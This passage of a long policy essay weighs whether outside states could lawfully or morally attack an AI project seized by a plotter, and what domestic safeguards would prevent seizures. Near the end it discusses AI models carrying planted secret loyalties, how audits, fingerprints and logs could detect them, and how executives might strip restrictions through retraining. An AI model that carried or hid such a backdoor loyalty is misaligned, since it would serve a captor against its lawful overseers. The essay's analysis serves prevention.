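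The escalation ladder then becomes a handicap, because it suits a dispute lasting months, and a captor would use the time between steps to copy the weights. But an outsider that went straight to missiles would be attacking a country that might have nuclear weapons, on evidence that might be a few hours old.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found a similar pressure in another RAND exercise, about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. In a suspected seizure, those procedures might be the only chance to notice that the alarm was false.

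Covert cyber sabotage takes preparation. American and Israeli intelligence services reportedly spent years on Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. To act within days of a seizure, an outsider would need to have broken into the AI project already. If the lawful government discovered the intrusion, it would reasonably assume that an attack was starting. The AI might also be able to keep the saboteurs out. Mazarr makes this point about states, arguing that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack.

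### Before and after the weights are copied

An attack on a data centre achieves most while the captor has only one copy of the weights, which may not be for long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up 5 terabytes and the connection carries 10 gigabits a second. The captor could send a copy abroad in a little over an hour. If the company had limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than four and a half days. Such limits give everyone more time to respond, but a captor who controlled the building could also carry the weights out on drives.

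Destroying one site may be enough if the captor controls only that site and has not yet copied the weights elsewhere. The lawful controller can probably start again from a backup. A general who has stormed a data centre is roughly in this position. A chief executive or a head of state can reach the backups too, so a single strike may never be enough to stop him. An insider working in secret will probably have copied the weights before anyone suspects him.

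A captor who has copied the AI elsewhere still needs chips to run it. Suppose the data centre he seized has 100,000 chips, each able to run ten copies at once, so he can run a million copies there. If he flees with the weights and can find only 500 chips, he can run 5,000. Research that a million copies could finish in a month would take 5,000 copies nearly 17 years, and by then his AI would be obsolete.

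Five thousand copies hacking around the clock could still do a lot of damage, and so could one copy that gave good advice on biological weapons. Denying a captor computing power would be a much more reliable way to stop him from running a country or overtaking other countries' research than to stop him from hurting people.

Cloud companies could do much of this without violence by checking who was renting large numbers of chips, and chip sellers could refuse to deal with unknown buyers. Delaney notes that even China might be unable to compete with the United States if it had the same models, because it has less computing power. A fugitive would have far less computing power than China.

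Denying computing power to a captor would be much harder if he had the weights and also controlled the country's data centres. Outsiders would have to destroy or cut off many sites, and Mazarr doubts that the great powers could do this to each other. Partial success might still slow the captor down. If outsiders destroyed 90 per cent of his chips and he could not replace them, a month's work would take him ten months. The delay would help only if somebody used it to remove him or catch up.

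Bombing would do least against an AI with a secret loyalty. In Forethought's story about Nathan Reeves, the American military is already using systems that secretly serve him, so destroying his laboratory would leave them all running. Outsiders would have to persuade the military to stop using them, probably without proof that anything was wrong.

### Who else uses the data centre

A physical attack on a data centre could harm people who have nothing to do with the AI. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, knocked out more than 600 government online services, including postal banking, and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup. A commercial data centre may serve hospitals, shops and payment systems in several countries, perhaps including the attacker's own.

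Attacking the power supply would not necessarily be less harmful. Data centres usually have backup generators and most homes do not, so homes across a city might lose power before the chips did. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks also includes some that go beyond anything on the MAIM ladder. The most extreme is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, so that the electromagnetic pulse ruins electronics across the country, which could set AI development back by years. Another is to assassinate leading AI researchers, who might be the captor's prisoners after a seizure.

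The harm would be smaller if data centres were far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and if frontier AI ran on separate machines from ordinary customers' data. Delaney adds that attacks on remote sites would be less likely to escalate. But a government might also be more willing to bomb a remote site than one in a suburb. If hospitals or banks relied on the captured AI itself, they would lose it wherever the data centre was.

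### Riding it out

The main alternative to attacking a captured AI is to make it less dangerous to everyone else. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy was inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

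Under Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI programmes abroad, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all prepare its infrastructure and population to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr also wants the United States to be able to retaliate after an attack on its AI, since he thinks the ability to strike back kept the peace between the nuclear powers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. All these proposals come from RAND, and Mueller and Mazarr also helped to write its critique of MAIM, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

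These strategies are mainly about rivalry between states, but resilience suits the problem of seizure well because it works whoever controls the AI. Better cyber defences protect a country from a captor, a hostile government or an AI that nobody controls. Resilience also does less harm if the alarm was false. Spending money on a stronger power grid, for example, leaves a country with a better grid and doesn't risk starting a war, as bombing a data centre would.

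But resilience takes years to build, so the work has to start long before anyone suspects a plot. It may also fail against a captor whose AI is overwhelmingly better than anyone else's. Mazarr thinks such a lead is unlikely because he expects AI to improve gradually, but a seizure could still be sudden.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller divides the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into protecting the project, threatening to retaliate and reassuring the potential attacker. A seizure could suddenly undo the reassurance and leave control over retaliation in doubt. The project's defenses would remain in place and protect whoever had seized it.

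In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine in detail how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. One difficulty, which they call the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may become aggressive because new people take office or current officials change their minds.

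Their model has a simple condition for peace. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage, V the loss its adversary would then suffer, and c the adversary's loss from fighting a preventive war now. If the adversary does not fight, its expected loss is p × V, so even after a convincing show of restraint it will hold back only if:

p ≤ c / V

If an adversary rates the harm from a war at 100 and the harm from an aggressive United States at 1,000, it will tolerate a chance of US aggression of up to 10 per cent. Suppose it sees a 7 per cent chance that the lawful government will turn aggressive and another 5 per cent chance that someone hostile will seize the US AI. The total is 12 per cent, so the adversary attacks, although it would have tolerated either danger alone. The lawful government can reduce the 7 per cent by showing restraint,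 but to reduce the 5 per cent it has to guard its AI better.

Real adversaries would be less sure than the one in this model that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States is about to get it. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes restraint more practical, because modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries' survival.

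Guarantees of this kind would be the most useful in a seizure if they still worked after the AI changed hands, but many forms of restraint would not. A general who has arrested the legislature can ignore a law that requires its approval for war. A model trained to respect other countries' sovereignty might resist him until he retrained it. Limits built into the chips could last longer, since he would have to bypass them or find other chips. However, Patell and Guest consider some of the strongest mechanisms speculative because they depend on technology that does not exist yet.

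## Would law or ethics permit an outside attack?

Under international law, an outsider could not lawfully attack an AI project just because it feared that someone might seize it. After a seizure, force could be lawful if the country's lawful government asked for help, if the UN Security Council authorised it, or if the captor attacked the outsider. Many governments hold that it could also be lawful if the captor was about to attack the outsider. Some moral philosophers would allow an earlier attack in extreme cases, but their reasons apply much better to a captor who is already dangerous than to a government that may one day lose control.

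### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans states from threatening or using force against one another's "territorial integrity or political independence", so an ultimatum backed by missiles may be unlawful even if nobody fires them. The ban has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to the peace, and under Article 51 states may defend themselves and one another "if an armed attack occurs".

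The UN Security Council could treat a seizure as a threat to the peace even if it happened inside one country. In 1994 it authorised an American-led force to remove the officers who had overthrown Haiti's elected president, and they agreed to leave while American troops were on their way. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. A member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but it can still vote on the use of force. A general who had captured the American government could therefore have his ambassador veto the use of force against him, as long as the other members still accepted the ambassador's credentials.

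Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. The debate usually starts with the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told the British that they would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and to show that they had done nothing excessive. The British envoy accepted this test and claimed that Britain had met it.

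The American and British governments, among others, take the *Caroline* test to mean that a state may strike an enemy who is about to attack. Opponents reply that the wording of Article 51 rules this out. Attacking to prevent a danger that is still years away has much less support. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no penalty.

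### The Nicaragua judgment

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, dealt at length with foreign involvement in a domestic struggle in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It had also mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. It claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua, alleging that Nicaragua was arming Salvadoran rebels.

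The judges rejected this defence. They held that giving weapons to rebels is wrongful but does not amount to an armed attack, and that one country can't defend another unless the other has declared itself the victim of an attack and asked for help. El Salvador did so only long after the American operations began. Those operations were also unnecessary, because the Salvadoran government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive months before. An outsider that bombed a data centre after loyal troops had retaken it would also struggle to show that its attack was necessary.

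The court did not decide whether a state may act against an imminent attack, because neither side raised the question. It did hold that each state may choose its own political system and foreign policy, and that the only rules limiting a state's weapons are those it has accepted. So unless a country has accepted a limit on AI, it does not break these rules by having a very powerful one, even if that frightens its neighbours.

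An outsider could use economic pressure, such as refusing to sell chips to the captor or ending all trade with him, unless a treaty required it to trade. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice considered that the United States had ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The court did not regard any of this as unlawful intervention.

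### Before and during a seizure

When a seizure is only feared, no armed attack has occurred and nobody may intend one. The outsider could not claim self-defence, so it might plead necessity instead.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for a plea of necessity in Article 25 of its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The state making the plea must have had no other way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and it cannot use the plea if it helped to cause the danger.

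In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. A seizure with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year is far from certain. Under Article 26, necessity also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may never depart from it. Most international lawyers include the ban on aggression among these rules. Necessity might at most excuse something milder, such as breaking into a foreign server to find out who controlled it.

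A seizure in progress does not by itself give other states a right to defend themselves, because a general who storms a data centre has used force only against his own government. Another state gains that right when he uses the AI to attack it or, if the *Caroline* test is good law, when he is plainly about to.

Even then, the outsider would be bombing the territory of a government that had not attacked it. Some states say this is lawful if the government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the attackers itself. The United States relied on this doctrine in 2014, when it bombed the jihadist group Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent, and several of its allies have also relied on it. Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected. The UN Charter does not include this wording, and critics fear that the doctrine lets powerful countries judge for themselves whether weaker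 ones are doing enough.

A government that had lost its main data centre to mutineers would not be "unable" to deal with them if it could cut off the electricity or retake the building by the evening. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who proposed limits on the doctrine in 2012, would normally expect the outsider to seek the government's consent, or ask it to act, before using force. The doctrine also does not justify force by an outsider that has not suffered an attack and does not face an imminent one.

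If the general becomes the government, the outsider no longer needs the doctrine. Under Article 10 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for what a successful rebel movement did before it took power, including any attack on foreigners.

The outsider would have to prove the facts, whatever its legal argument. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident. The court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". An outsider relying on an alarm that is right one time in four would have a much weaker case.

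### What an invitation changes

Force that would otherwise be illegal can be lawful if the government of the country concerned agrees to it. The general rule, in Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, permits only what the government agreed to.

Benin's government used this rule to defeat a coup. On 7 December 2025 soldiers led by Lieutenant-Colonel Pascal Tigri took over the state television station and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon was still free, and his government twice asked neighbouring Nigeria for help. The Nigerian presidency published parts of both requests, which Oso, Nnorom and colleagues (2025) quote in *Democracy Survives*. Benin's foreign ministry first asked for immediate air support. It then asked for surveillance and rapid-response aircraft under Beninese coordination, and for ground troops "strictly for missions approved by the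 Beninese Command authority".

Nigerian jets helped drive the plotters from the television station and a military camp, and the coup had failed by evening. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, later said in an interview that Talon had telephoned the Nigerian president directly and that Nigerian forces had secured the area within 12 hours (Channels Television, *Nigeria Foiled Benin Republic Coup Attempt Within 12 Hours*, 2026). Some of the troops were still in Benin at the time of the interview but were about to leave.

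According to Vanguard's *Coup* (2025), Nigeria's air force also said it had acted under the protocols and standby-force mandate of ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States. This would have been a weaker legal argument on its own, because Article 53 of the Charter requires regional organisations to get the Security Council's permission for enforcement action. Because Benin consented, Nigeria's action was not enforcement against Benin and did not need that permission.

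ECOWAS had faced a harder case in Niger two years earlier. On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS imposed sanctions and gave the officers a week to restore him, threatening force if they did not. They refused, and ECOWAS activated its standby force on 10 August but never sent it.

Bazoum was a prisoner, and the officers controlled the capital. He published an appeal in the *Washington Post* asking the United States and other countries to help restore constitutional order, but he did not expressly ask them to invade. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can still invite foreign troops after it has lost control of its country. ECOWAS had acted on such an invitation in 2017, when it sent troops into The Gambia at the request of Adama Barrow. Barrow had won the presidential election but had to take his oath in Senegal because the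 defeated president refused to leave. The Security Council had recognised Barrow as president without explicitly authorising force.

ECOWAS members had also agreed in a 1999 protocol that the organisation could act when someone overthrew an elected government. Some lawyers read this as advance consent, which would have strengthened the case for intervening in Niger. Others doubt that a general promise can replace an actual request.

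Legal differences only partly explain why Benin got help and Niger did not. Vanguard's *Why West African troops overturned Benin's coup but watched others succeed* (2025), an AFP news agency article, emphasises that Talon was free to call for help, but also that he still had loyal troops and partial control of the country. Nigeria had economic interests in Benin and worried about jihadists crossing the border. An ECOWAS source said that regional leaders were determined not to "repeat their error in Niger", where sanctions and empty threats had failed. Niger's junta stayed in power, and it left ECOWAS along with the juntas of Mali and Burkina Faso. In 2023 Mali and Burkina Faso had also promised to treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves, which must have made an invasion much less attractive.

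A government that had lost its AI but could still contact the outside world might ask for foreign help, as Talon did. It could ask another state to block the captor's internet traffic, cut his electricity or even bomb the data centre. That state would have to stay within the request, so permission to disable the cooling system would not include permission to copy the model weights. The risk of such copying might make a government hesitate to invite a rival near its most valuable technology. The government's consent would also not cover copies that the captor had moved to a third country.

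An AI company could let outsiders into its own computer systems, but only the state could consent to a military attack on its territory. Outsiders would also have to check who was speaking for the state, because someone who had seized an advanced AI might be able to use it to imitate the president's voice and convince foreign governments that everything was under control.

### When the ruler is the captor

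Other states have almost no legal grounds for using force against an elected president who seizes his own country's AI. They normally treat the head of state as speaking for the country, even if many of its lawyers think he has broken the constitution. The judges in the Nicaragua case rejected a right to intervene at the request of an opposition, because such a right would leave almost nothing of the rule against intervention. A legislature or supreme court that had declared the president a usurper would have a better claim to speak for the country than an ordinary opposition party, but it is doubtful that either could lawfully invite foreign troops.

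If loyal officers tried to take the AI from the president, he himself could ask a foreign ally to help defeat them, as Benin's President Talon asked Nigeria. Many lawyers think that outsiders should help neither side once the fighting becomes a civil war, but a quick intervention might be over before then.

In 2005 UN members agreed that the Security Council could act when a government was failing to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. Seizing an AI system is not one of these crimes, though a ruler might later use the system to commit one. Even before that, outsiders could withdraw recognition, refuse to trade and stop supplying chips.

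### Hacking instead of bombing

The ban on force can apply to cyberattacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial but influential guide written by legal experts for a NATO-affiliated research centre, treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as force. The first edition's expert group agreed that Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force. They disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force.

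Hackers who destroyed thousands of chips by turning off the cooling would probably be using force. Erasing model weights is harder to classify, because it causes no physical damage even if the weights are worth more than the building that houses them. France has said it does not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as force. Locking the AI's captor out of his account for a day would almost certainly not count as force.

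An operation below that level may still be unlawful. Most governments that have stated a view think a serious cyber intrusion can violate another country's sovereignty, though Britain has argued that no separate sovereignty rule applies to cyber operations. A state that has been wronged by another may take countermeasures against it, which are non-violent acts that would normally be illegal. But a seizure does not usually wrong other states by itself, so they could not take countermeasures until the captor had broken some obligation to them.

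Private companies have even less freedom, because the right of self-defence in Article 51 belongs to states. Employees of an AI company who hacked a competitor to disable a captured model would be committing a crime in most countries. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for self-defence, and Congress did not pass bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 that would have created a limited one. A government could order its own agencies to act, or hire the company to help them, but it would be responsible for what the company did on its instructions.

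### How serious must the threat be?

An attack could be illegal and still be right. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop atrocities in Kosovo, without the UN Security Council's approval. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Someone could make the same claim about an attack on a seized AI.

Michael Walzer gave the best-known moral standard for striking first in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought the *Caroline* test too strict, but he also rejected wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger. His intermediate standard allows a state to strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. Walzer believed that Israel faced such a threat in June 1967, when Egypt had closed an important strait to Israeli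 ships and massed its army near the border.

A seizure that is only feared fails this test, because the government has no hostile intent and the person who might have it may not exist. An actual seizure could pass, but taking the AI from his own government doesn't show that the general intends to hurt anyone abroad. Outsiders would need further evidence, such as threats against them or orders to design weapons for use against a neighbour. The third condition would be the easiest to meet, since a captor with a working AI may grow more dangerous every week.

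In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban concluded that giving everyone a general right to attack future threats would lead to far too many wars. Each rival can nearly always find signs that the other will become dangerous. If one may attack on those grounds, the other has reason to fear an attack and can claim the same right to strike first.

Luban made an exception for the likely victims of what he called rogue states, which combine militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do serious harm. He also argued that imminence matters largely because imminent attacks are very likely to happen. If outsiders could know that an attack further in the future was just as likely, they would have a similar reason to prevent it.

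Some captors would fit Luban's exception. A ruler who had already invaded two neighbours and had just taken personal control of a powerful AI would be a strong candidate. An unknown colonel would not be, because he has no such record. A lawful government whose only fault was poor security would not be either.

### If the captor could rule permanently

The best moral argument for an early attack is that a captor with a decisive strategic advantage might never lose power, and his AI might keep pursuing his aims after his death. The people he oppressed, including those not yet born, would then have no chance of getting free.

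The possibility that a captor could soon become unbeatable is a serious reason to doubt the usual requirement that a threat be imminent. People normally have to wait because they can still defend themselves later, when the danger is clearer and may even have passed. If a captor will be unbeatable by next month, outsiders do not have that option, and their last chance to stop him might come long before he is ready to attack anyone. Walzer himself, discussing Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor, accepted in 2002 that immediate action might sometimes be the only reasonable response to a threat that was not yet imminent.

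The argument depends on a chain of assumptions, however. Suppose that an alarm has a 25 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier example, and that half of all captors are hostile. Suppose also that a hostile captor has a 20 per cent chance of making his power permanent, and that a strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping him:

0.25 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.0125

On these invented figures, one strike in 80 would prevent a permanent tyranny. If each strike killed 200 people and had no other effects, 16,000 people would die for each tyranny prevented. That might still be worthwhile, because a permanent world dictatorship could easily be worse. But if one strike in ten started a nuclear war, 80 strikes would start eight, and the deaths would be as permanent as the loss of freedom under the captor's rule.

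Treating permanent tyranny as infinitely bad does not avoid this comparison, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it would then justify an attack. Outsiders could bomb any country with advanced AI, since any lawful leader might become a tyrant, and anyone who feared those outsiders could bomb them for the same reason. A state that destroyed its only serious competitor might also gain the kind of unchallengeable power it had claimed to be preventing.

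The permanence argument is most persuasive in the few cases where a hostile captor will soon be beyond anyone's reach, force can still stop him, and the outsider has very good evidence that he controls the AI. Once he can run hidden copies elsewhere, bombing the original data centre would kill people without ending his power. The argument doesn't justify missiles where cutting off his chips or electricity would work.

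### The people a strike would kill

Even a strike that stopped a terrible captor could kill people who had done nothing wrong. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), Jeff McMahan argues that people lose their right not to be attacked only if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. A general planning a war of conquest is responsible for such a threat, but before the war starts his soldiers may not be, because they may know nothing about the plan and some would refuse to take part.

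If an outsider attacks before a seizure, nobody at the data centre is responsible for one. The guards are protecting it from the people the outsider fears, so killing them to prevent a seizure is especially hard to defend. The lawful government would be a victim of both the plotters and the foreign attacker.

One reply is that the government and the company chose to build something so dangerous. A well-known example from McMahan partly supports this. A careful driver keeps his car in good condition, but through bad luck it swerves towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, because the driver knowingly chose an activity that carries a small risk of killing someone. An AI company's leaders also impose a risk on others, and they do so for profit.

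But the pedestrian may act only because the car is already heading for him. The general risk that cars swerve would not have justified killing the driver the evening before. If the same reasoning applies to AI, the company's leaders might become liable to some harm after a seizure, though not before it. This reasoning is much harder to extend to a technician who repairs the air conditioning or a patient whose hospital uses the same data centre.

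If a general seizes a rival's AI, the soldiers who stormed the building share responsibility for his crime. Whether they are also responsible for a threat to foreigners depends on what they know and what he plans. The engineers he holds prisoner are innocent under any theory of responsibility. An attack might still be justified as the lesser evil, but the attacker would have to show that it would save vastly more people than it killed. This was also the strongest justification Britain could claim for killing French sailors at Mers-el-Kébir.

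Uncertainty further weakens the moral case. If an outsider attacks a country because it reasonably but wrongly believes a seizure has happened there, people may blame it less, but its victims are still innocent. They would have good reason to demand compensation, which states rarely pay willingly.

### Could anyone be trusted with the rule?

A state that attacked an AI project would be claiming a right that other states could claim too. Its leaders might sincerely believe that a tyrant was about to become unbeatable, but less honest governments could say the same about any rival whose politics they disliked, and they would also decide who had "seized" the system. In 2014 Russia justified its intervention in Ukraine partly by showing the Security Council a letter in which Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who had fled the country after mass protests, asked for Russian troops. A government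 looking for an excuse to destroy a competitor's AI could get a similar letter from a dismissed executive or an exiled politician.

Weaker countries would have little use for such a right, because they could not safely exercise it. The International Court of Justice warned in 1949, in a case about British mine-clearing in Albanian waters, that a right of intervention would in practice belong to the most powerful states. Advanced AI would increase this imbalance, because the states most able to attack would often have the most to gain from removing a competitor.

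Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane thought better institutions could reduce this kind of abuse. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they proposed that a state should have to present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking, and that an impartial commission should investigate afterwards. The attacker would face penalties, such as paying for the damage, if the attack turned out to be unjustified, and states that had opposed it would have to bear some of the costs if it was justified. These rules were meant to discourage both reckless attacks and obstruction of justified ones. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democratic states could consider the request under similar rules.

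Having to show others the evidence of a suspected seizure could prevent some disastrous mistakes. A foreign government might recognise a forged leak, or know that the soldiers outside a data centre were there to guard it. But the Council would have to meet within hours if the captor was about to copy the weights, and the outsider might refuse to reveal how its spies had got into the project. The outsider could prepare by showing its methods to a few other governments beforehand, though any of them might leak them.

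Reviewing the attack afterwards would also be difficult. The bombs might have destroyed the access logs showing who controlled the AI, and killed the engineers who could have explained them. A nuclear power that disliked the verdict could refuse to pay, and nobody could force it to. The proposal would probably do much less to restrain the United States or China than a middle-sized country that depended on its allies.

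## Would the threat of intervention prevent seizures, and what else would?

The threat of foreign intervention might deter some officers from storming a data centre, but it would probably do little to stop an executive working in secret or a ruler acting by decree. It could also make a seizure more dangerous by giving the captor a reason to copy the AI quickly. Safeguards inside the country that owns the AI look more promising, though several depend on the goodwill of the people they are meant to restrain.

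### How plotters might respond

A plotter has less to gain from seizing an AI if foreigners are likely to destroy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer values a captured AI at 100 and expects to lose 40 if his plot fails. Without a threat of intervention, the plot is worth trying if his chance of seizing the AI is above about 29 per cent. If outsiders would undo half of all successful seizures, leaving the captor as badly off as if he had failed, he needs a chance above about 57 per cent.

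But he could also plan to copy the weights in the first hour. If that cut the outsiders' chance of undoing the seizure from 50 to 10 per cent, he would need only a 32 per cent chance of success, hardly more than he needed before the threat. The threat would then deter very few plotters and give the rest a reason to hide copies at once. A captor with hidden copies might even threaten to publish the weights if anyone attacked him. All of this is conjecture, since nobody has yet seized a frontier AI under such a threat.

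The best evidence that foreign reactions influence plotters comes from ordinary coups. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that the great majority of successful coups before 1991 kept their leaders in power for years, whereas most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to a competitive election within five years. The countries that relied most on Western aid held such elections first. Marinov and Goemans think Western pressure also helps explain why coups became rarer after the Cold War. But soldiers still took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023. The United States or China could also ignore foreign disapproval much more easily than any of these countries.

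A threat can also win the captor some support. In 2023, ECOWAS threatened to use force in Niger against the officers who had seized power, and on the day the ultimatum ran out, thousands of people gathered in a stadium in the capital to cheer them. The rally is weak evidence of what most people thought, because opponents of military rule had good reason to stay at home. But the officers, who were holding the president prisoner, could now present themselves as defenders of the country.

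### How owners might respond

An attack, or the fear of one, can push a government to hide what it is doing. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's nuclear programme was drifting before Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined effort to build a weapon. Pakistan reportedly moved its warheads in lightly guarded vans because it feared an American raid. Oscar Delaney of IAPS reasons that a government expecting sabotage of its AI might avoid racing visibly, or continue in hardened underground data centres. He gives no evidence for this, but the two nuclear cases are consistent with it. An underground site would be harder for foreigners to watch, and whoever commanded its guards would be very well placed to seize the AI.

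A ruler could also use the danger of a seizure to take personal control. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow him in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that greatly increased the powers of his office. That plot was real, and no foreign army had threatened to intervene, so the case shows only that a leader who survives a coup attempt can use it to gain power. A foreign government that publicly warned about disloyal engineers would give a ruler the same justification.

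The evidence that anyone would fake a seizure to bring in foreign forces is indirect. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Alan Kuperman argued that Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders provoked stronger opponents partly because they expected the West to rescue them. Other scholars think he gives that expectation too much weight. The comparison is also imperfect because those leaders took enormous risks to attract help, whereas a dismissed executive might need only forged documents and a sympathetic embassy.

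### Making a plotter find accomplices

AI might remove a plotter's need for other people, and most of the safeguards that Forethought recommends would restore it. For military AI, Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto them. An army would reasonably object that this is too slow in a war, but it might accept the extra approvals for operations at home, where an honest commander seldom needs to act within seconds.

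The same idea applies inside an AI company. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and more than one person would review every piece of code used to build a model. A chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in the model would then have to corrupt several teams.

Developers can also train AI to refuse to help with a seizure. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and to refuse requests to bypass a company's security or plant secret loyalties. Planting a loyalty needs a separate rule because it may not be illegal. But a coup consists largely of tasks that look ordinary. Someone who asks an AI to find a flaw in military software may want to repair it or exploit it, and the request looks the same either way. An instruction to obey the law also does little when two people both claim to be the lawful president.

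If a company logs how people use its models and reviews the logs alongside each user's job, it may find a suspicious pattern across a hundred ordinary-looking conversations that no single one would reveal. Forethought also suggests that an AI could alert independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. Such alerts might be valuable, but a false one about a head of state could start the crisis it was supposed to prevent.

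Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and its change history, as well as the model. This would make narrow loyalties easier to find, because planting one may take unusual techniques that leave traces in the code or data. Developers should also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from all its weights, and store it in several safe places. If anyone later alters the weights, the fingerprint will no longer match, but it can't reveal a loyalty that was already there when it was taken.

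Buying AI from several suppliers would give an army a further check, because one disloyal executive could not compromise all of its systems. Forethought also proposes sharing the most dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. This increases the number of people who might leak or steal them, though by far less than publishing them would.

The hardest safeguard to build is security against a company's own executives. Companies could put unrestricted versions of a model behind an interface that records every use, require several people to approve access, or avoid making such versions at all. But researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining might remove the restrictions. Forethought says this problem needs more research, and it wants companies to appoint teams to act as disloyal executives, who would try to gain access to an unrestricted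 model and to plant a loyalty in a model under realistic conditions.

### Who could take the safeguards away?

The table combines Forethought's analysis with inferences about who holds the relevant powers.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What might stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Divided military command | A head of state, perhaps with a compliant legislature | Officers and judges who would lose their say |
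| AI that refuses to help | Anyone able to retrain the model | The need for engineers, chips and time |
| Independent audits | A chief executive or a government | Auditors free to announce that they have lost access |
| Several suppliers | The government as buyer | The cost of switching, and companies that would lose business |
| Logging | Whoever runs the logging system | Copies of the logs held elsewhere |
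| Security that binds executives | Executives and the board together | Staff who notice, and customers whose contracts require it |

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on his way to power, but gives reasons to think they would still help. Many people would seize power only if it were easy, so a safeguard that takes effort to remove may be enough to stop them. A measure that takes little of researchers' time is harder to abolish on the excuse that it slows them down. And a government cannot change the terms on which a company supplies its AI unless the company agrees.

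The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports that last point, because the government could still turn to other suppliers. A contract protects against a ruler only if most other suppliers insist on similar terms.

Forethought also mentions sharing decisions between countries, and gives the Quebec Agreement as a model. Under this secret 1943 agreement, neither the United States nor Britain could use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The United States asked for and received Britain's consent in July 1945 to use the bomb against Japan. But Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it needed American help much more than the Americans needed British scientists. A similar veto over AI would probably last only as long as the leading country still needed its partner.

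### When the guards are the ruler's friends

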